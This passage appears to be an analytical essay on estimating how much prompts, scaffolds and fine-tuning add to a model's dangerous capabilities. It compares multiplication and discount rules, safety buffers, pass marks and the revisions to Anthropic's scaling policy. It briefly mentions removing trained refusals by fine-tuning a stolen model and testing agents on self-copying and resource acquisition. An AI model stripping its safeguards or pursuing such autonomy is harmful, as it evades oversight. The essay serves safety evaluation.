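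Finally, the benchmarks are becoming saturated. The curve of score against training compute is flat near 99.9%, so plain models could not be used to measure how much compute that score is worth. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated too. An outside evaluator can still test a new model with and without a prompt or scaffold and report the change in points, as Li and colleagues did for harnesses. Converting those points into compute would require a series of models of different sizes with the same reasoning training, and only the developers could supply one for the newest closed models.

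## The product in precautionary estimates

Someone deciding whether a model needs protective measures wants a figure that the true gain from a stack of enhancements is unlikely to exceed. This can be much higher than the most likely figure, which is what a forecaster wants.

Suppose three enhancements have separate gains of 20x, 10x and 5x on a dangerous task. An assessor expects them to overlap and guesses a combined gain of 50x. The assessor's uncertainty follows a bell curve in orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3). The true gain then has a 5% chance of exceeding 330x and a 1% chance of exceeding 730x. The product of the separate gains, 1,000x, is a bad forecast because it is 20 times the best guess, but it works much better as a cautious upper figure because the true gain has only about a 1 in 200 chance of exceeding it.

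But that probability depends on the assessor's best guess. If the best guess were 142x, the true gain would have about a 1 in 22 chance of exceeding the same product. Multiplying three gains therefore gives a high number without measuring how cautious that number is.

### The product as a ceiling

There are fairly good reasons to use the product as a ceiling. In controlled experiments, enhancements overlap more often than they compound, so the product is usually too high. Published gains also tend to be too high. The calculation needs no composability constant, so two assessors with the same list of gains get the same answer, and neither can lower it by arguing that two techniques are similar.

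A high figure also leaves some room for techniques that don't exist yet. Davidson and colleagues expect people to keep finding new ones, and those people need not work for the model's developer. Few organisations could afford the roughly $50 million worth of compute used to train GPT-4, but some of the fine-tuning methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed cost less than a ten-thousandth of the original training.

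But this room is accidental. In the example, the product is 20 times the best guess only because the assessor expects heavy overlap. If the three gains did multiply, the known enhancements would account for the whole 1,000x and leave no room for new ones.

The product is also not an upper bound when enhancements compound, and they may compound most on dangerous tasks. Davidson and colleagues describe early tests of whether AI agents could copy themselves and acquire resources. The tasks included finding a password in a file system, creating a Bitcoin wallet and setting up a language model on a rented server. The 2023 agents completed only the easiest tasks. Enhancements can compound on the harder ones because these require many correct steps in a row.

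Some enhancements in narrow but potentially dangerous domains have no CEG, so an assessor who multiplies only the available figures treats them as if they were worth 1x. Davidson and colleagues give the example of a team that connected GPT-4 to the web and to a robot that handles liquids. The system planned and carried out the synthesis of several chemicals.

When enhancements overlap, the product can instead be so high that every model crosses every threshold. The five totals in the SaferAI draft multiply to far more than the ratio of GPT-4's training compute to GPT-2's, which is about 10,000. An assessor who believed that product would have to conclude that GPT-2 with the enhancements of late 2023 was more dangerous than GPT-4 without them. A threshold that even GPT-2 crosses can't help a developer decide which models to protect.

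The product also grows with the length of the list. Ten techniques worth 3x each multiply to about 59,000x. If the assessor adds another prompt that duplicates an existing one, the estimate triples although the model is no more capable. A more thorough search of the literature therefore makes every model look more dangerous.

### One threshold, three answers

Suppose an assessor judges that a model would need 100x more effective compute to reach a dangerous level. The known enhancements are again worth 20x, 10x and 5x, all measured on the dangerous task. The table compares three rules for combining them.

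| Rule | Combined gain | Position relative to the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count only the largest gain | 20x | 5x short |
| Discount with M = 0.6 | 20 × 10^0.6 × 5^0.36 = 142x | 1.4x past |
| Multiply | 20 × 10 × 5 = 1,000x | 10x past |

Every row uses the same model, threshold and three measurements, so whether the developer needs to act depends only on the rule.

The discounted figure is inconclusive because the result crosses the threshold at M = 0.51. Lifland and colleagues would defend values of M from 0.3 to 0.8. The low end gives 46x, which is below the threshold, and the high end gives about 350x, which is well above it.

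The stack reaches the threshold if its true gain is at least a tenth of the product. If the second and third enhancements each lose the same share of their gain to overlap, the interaction ratio must be at least 0.32 at each step. The rough estimate from Patel and Han's training experiments was 0.34, just high enough, while the one for tree search and reflection on HotpotQA was 0.12, far too low. These estimates aren't a good guide to this model because neither comes from a dangerous task.

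The distance of 100x is also an estimate. If the true distance is 200x, the discounted stack falls short, and if it is 15x, the largest enhancement is enough by itself. Outsiders can't check the distance for the newest closed models because the training compute figures are unpublished.

The assessor also has to decide how long the answer should remain valid. With M = 0.3, the model is a factor of 2.2 below the threshold. The SaferAI draft's trend for the same value of M is 0.6 orders of magnitude per year, which would close the gap in about seven months. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for a single model, since Lifland and colleagues expect diminishing returns from repeatedly enhancing the same base model. But a developer that publishes a model's weights needs the answer to hold for years.

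### What each error costs

A developer can fail to protect a dangerous model (a miss) or restrict a harmless one (a false alarm), and the two errors rarely cost the same. Let p be the probability that the stack takes the model past the threshold. If protective measures would prevent the harm completely, they are worth taking when

p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm).

The developer should act when p is above 50% if both errors are equally bad, and when p is above 5% if a miss is 19 times as bad as the other error. The table applies this to the assessor whose best guess is 50x.

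| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Act if p is above | Gain that the stack has this chance of exceeding | Decision at a distance of 100x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 50% | 50x | Don't act |
| 3 times | 25% | 110x | Act |
| 19 times | 5% | 330x | Act |
| 99 times | 1% | 730x | Act |

Recommending protection becomes the better choice once a miss is more than 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm. So an assessor who thinks the model will probably stay below the threshold should still recommend protection if a miss would be three times as bad.

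When a miss would be worse than a false alarm, an assessor is therefore justified in using a figure above the best guess, but not just any high figure. Using the product in this example amounts to treating a miss as more than 200 times as bad as a false alarm, which may be right for a weapon that could kill millions of people but is hard to defend for a model that might write slightly better spam. Multiplying the gains hides both this ratio and the uncertainty, whereas an assessor who states them openly lets others dispute them.

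The ratio also depends on how the developer releases the model. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can restrict it when someone finds a better scaffold. Davidson and colleagues suggest monitoring what users send and receive, blocking risky features and limiting how often people can use the model. They think such monitoring might reduce the need for large safety margins. These measures don't work once the weights are public, because the developer can't take them back. The same model could therefore reasonably pass a test at 25% for release through the developer's servers and fail one at 5% for public release of its weights.

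False alarms also do harm, by delaying useful applications and using up the time of people who could be testing something else. If the estimate is so high that every model triggers an alarm, the developer may stop paying attention to it.

### Testing with the best available stack

Davidson and colleagues recommend testing dangerous capabilities with the best enhancements available. In the example, a tester would give the model all three enhancements and test it on the dangerous task or a harmless substitute. The score would already include any overlap or compounding, so the tester wouldn't need a rule for combining the gains. If the threshold is a level of performance on that task, the tester wouldn't need a baseline curve either.

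The best stack isn't always the largest one. Adding reflection to a small Llama model with tools made it worse, and the order of fine-tuning and prompt search made a large difference to Mistral. A tester who runs the model once with every enhancement could therefore miss its best performance. Trying all seven combinations of three enhancements is easy, but with a longer list the tester has to choose which combinations to try. Reporting the highest of many noisy scores overstates the result somewhat, but in a safety test overestimating a model is usually less harmful than underestimating it.

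A model may also fail a test because it refuses the task. Anthropic (2023) warned of this in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. It expected that a thief could almost certainly remove a model's trained refusals by fine-tuning it for under 1% of the training cost. If theft is part of the risk, testers need a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

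A test result applies only to attackers whose budget is similar to the tester's or smaller. Some enhancements multiply inference compute by 100 or more, which a government could afford but a criminal group might not be able to afford for long.

Davidson and colleagues point out that even a careful test gives only a lower bound, because someone may find a better technique later. Anthropic acknowledged in the same policy that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do. Testers have a few weeks, while outsiders may have years and can use everything researchers publish in the meantime.

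Some critics think this leaves testers with no good option, because weak scaffolds give false reassurance, and developing and publishing strong ones makes AI models more capable. Testers can avoid the second problem by publishing a score without the scaffold. The size of the first problem depends on how much a better scaffold would help. METR's comparison of coding scaffolds is mildly reassuring for software tasks, but the ARC-AGI-3 results are not reassuring at all.

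### How large a safety buffer should be

A safety buffer triggers protective measures at a capability level below the one thought dangerous, which leaves room for gains the test missed. Anthropic's 2023 policy set a buffer of 6x in effective compute. The table shows how a 6x buffer affects the three rules.

| Distance to the danger level | Buffer | Combined gain that triggers measures | Largest gain only (20x) | M = 0.6 (142x) | Product (1,000x) |
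| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100x | None | 100x | No | Yes | Yes |
| 100x | 6x | 17x | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000x | 6x | 167x | No | No | Yes |
| 10,000x | 6x | 1,667x | No | No | No |

With the buffer, the largest enhancement alone is enough to trigger protective measures at a distance of 100x, so the combination rules give the same result. At 1,000x, they give different results again. A buffer shifts the range of distances in which the choice of rule matters but doesn't eliminate that range.

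If the developer has tested the whole stack, the buffer only has to cover gains made after the test. These are marginal gains, which are safer to multiply.

Anthropic chose a 6x buffer mainly to allow for further training. It planned to test a model after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and wanted the buffer to exceed that interval so that training could continue during the tests. If training continued up to the next test, a factor of 1.5 would remain for better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. Anthropic also planned to test every three months to catch such improvements.

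Whether a 1.5x buffer is enough depends on how fast enhancements improve. At the 3x per year that MacAskill and Moorhouse used, the buffer covers the 1.3x gain after three months but not the 1.7x gain after six. At the 10x per year implied by the SaferAI draft, the gain is already 1.8x after three months. Progress can also come in sudden jumps that these average rates don't show. Reasoning training was worth roughly 10x for o1, and a single advance of that size would exceed the buffer.

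### What a lower pass mark does

A developer can also build in a margin by making the test easier to pass, so that it gives an earlier warning. Davidson and colleagues suggest lowering either the success rate that counts as passing a task or the number of tasks a model has to pass. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time and a threshold as met if the model passed at least half the tasks.

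The S-shaped HumanEval curve that Lifland and colleagues fitted to plain models gives an idea of how large this margin might be. On that curve, a tenfold rise in compute adds about 1.16 to the log-odds of success. Going from 10% to 50% success adds 2.2, so it takes roughly 80 times the compute. If success rates on a dangerous task rose twice as fast, the same pass mark would be worth only 9x. On the HumanEval curve, a 6x buffer is equivalent to lowering the pass mark from 50% to 29%.

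A pass mark is practical because a tester can apply it without a baseline curve, but without the curve nobody knows how much compute its margin is equivalent to. Part of the margin may also be taken up by enhancements that already exist. Someone who can recognise a correct result and make ten independent attempts raises a 10% success rate to 65%. For a task like that, a 10% pass mark mostly allows for repeated sampling, which anyone can use today, and leaves less room for future enhancements.

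A low pass mark also does not help evaluators anticipate enhancements that work only in combination, because a model that scores zero without the full set is below any pass mark.

### Anthropic's policy since 2023

For example, Anthropic has dealt with later enhancements under its policy mainly by repeating its assessments at intervals. It gave up its numerical buffer after a year.

| Version | When further training triggers new tests | How it allows for better fine-tuning and tools | Buffer |
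| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0, September 2023 | Every 4x in effective compute | Tests every three months | 6x |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Every 4x in effective compute | Tests after six months of accumulated enhancements | No fixed size |
| 2.2, May 2025 | 4x in effective compute on automated tests in risky domains | Tests after six months, by the calendar | No fixed size |
| 3.4, July 2026 | No interval in effective compute | A report on risks every three to six months | No fixed size |

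The first version had separate triggers for training and for enhancements because its measure of training progress, effective compute, might not reflect the enhancements. Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute that a model would have needed without any improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques, and tracked it through measures such as loss on a test set. A new web browser or scaffold doesn't change a model's loss, so it could make the model much more dangerous without increasing its measured effective compute.

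The first version also let Anthropic correct for too much caution. If a model triggered an alarm and Anthropic then found that the test had created a buffer of more than 6x, it could write new tests, provided the model was not close to the danger level. If a deployed model turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic promised to stop offering it to new customers and to check existing uses for serious risks.

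A review after the first year, recorded in Anthropic's public log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), showed that the buffer was hard to apply. The tests in one domain did not explicitly aim to establish the 6x buffer, because the available techniques couldn't predict a buffer with confidence. Anthropic relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Some tests also left out basic techniques such as chain of thought or choosing the best of several answers.

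Anthropic judged that the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. It may have been right, but the gains from the omitted techniques were not obviously small. In the 2023 survey, the gain from verification on school mathematics was over four times the buffer. The gain on a biology or hacking test could be very different, and can only be measured by including verification in the test.

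Anthropic removed the buffer from its policy in October 2024, before the better-known rewrite of February 2026. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to predict the precise buffer a model needs. Anthropic replaced the number with general requirements that testers match the effort it expected from potential attackers and informally estimate how further scaling and research would affect the results. It also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

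The longer interval makes sense if it leads to better tests, since a weak test can miss more than three months of progress. But it also gives outsiders twice as long to improve on the last tested stack.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) explicitly defines the six months as calendar time, because the company did "not yet have a metric to estimate the impact of these improvements more precisely". The CEG was meant to be such a metric. Anthropic had quantified a buffer two years earlier, but its choice of calendar time suggests that it didn't consider the available estimates good enough for this purpose.

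The 2025 version also required Anthropic to assess whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". If Anthropic couldn't show this, it had to act as if the model had crossed the threshold. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a precautionary rule should, but leaves open how large an advance must be to count as surprising. Someone who expects growth of 3x per year wouldn't be surprised by a gain of 1.7x in six months, but another jump like o1 would probably surprise most people.

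The February 2026 rewrite changed Anthropic's commitment to pause as well as its testing schedule. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now promises to delay highly capable models mainly when it has a clear lead or when all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments that their own models are safe.

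The rewrite also introduced published Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses its models and discusses whether the benefits justify the risks. The 2025 version included a trigger of 4x in effective compute, but the current one doesn't. None of the changes listed since February 2026 mentions the trigger, so Anthropic must have dropped it in the rewrite.

These changes affect the consequences of a mistaken estimate. Under the first version, an estimate that was too high could stop a training run. Under the current one, an estimate is part of a broader argument about risk, so an overestimate does less harm. But an underestimate is easier to miss, because no fixed number triggers a response.

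Risk Reports cover all publicly deployed models, so Anthropic should reconsider older models as new techniques appear. It must also publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or when it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. A better scaffold for an older public model meets neither condition, so Anthropic might not assess its effect until the next regular report, up to six months later.

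The current policy contains one multiplication, in a footnote that explains what it would mean for AI progress to double in speed. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3x in a year, for an "effective scaleup" of 9x. At double speed, one year would bring two years' progress, or 81x. The example multiplies two broad drivers of progress, not separate prompts and tools, and Anthropic uses it to define a rate of progress, not to estimate how far someone could enhance an existing model.
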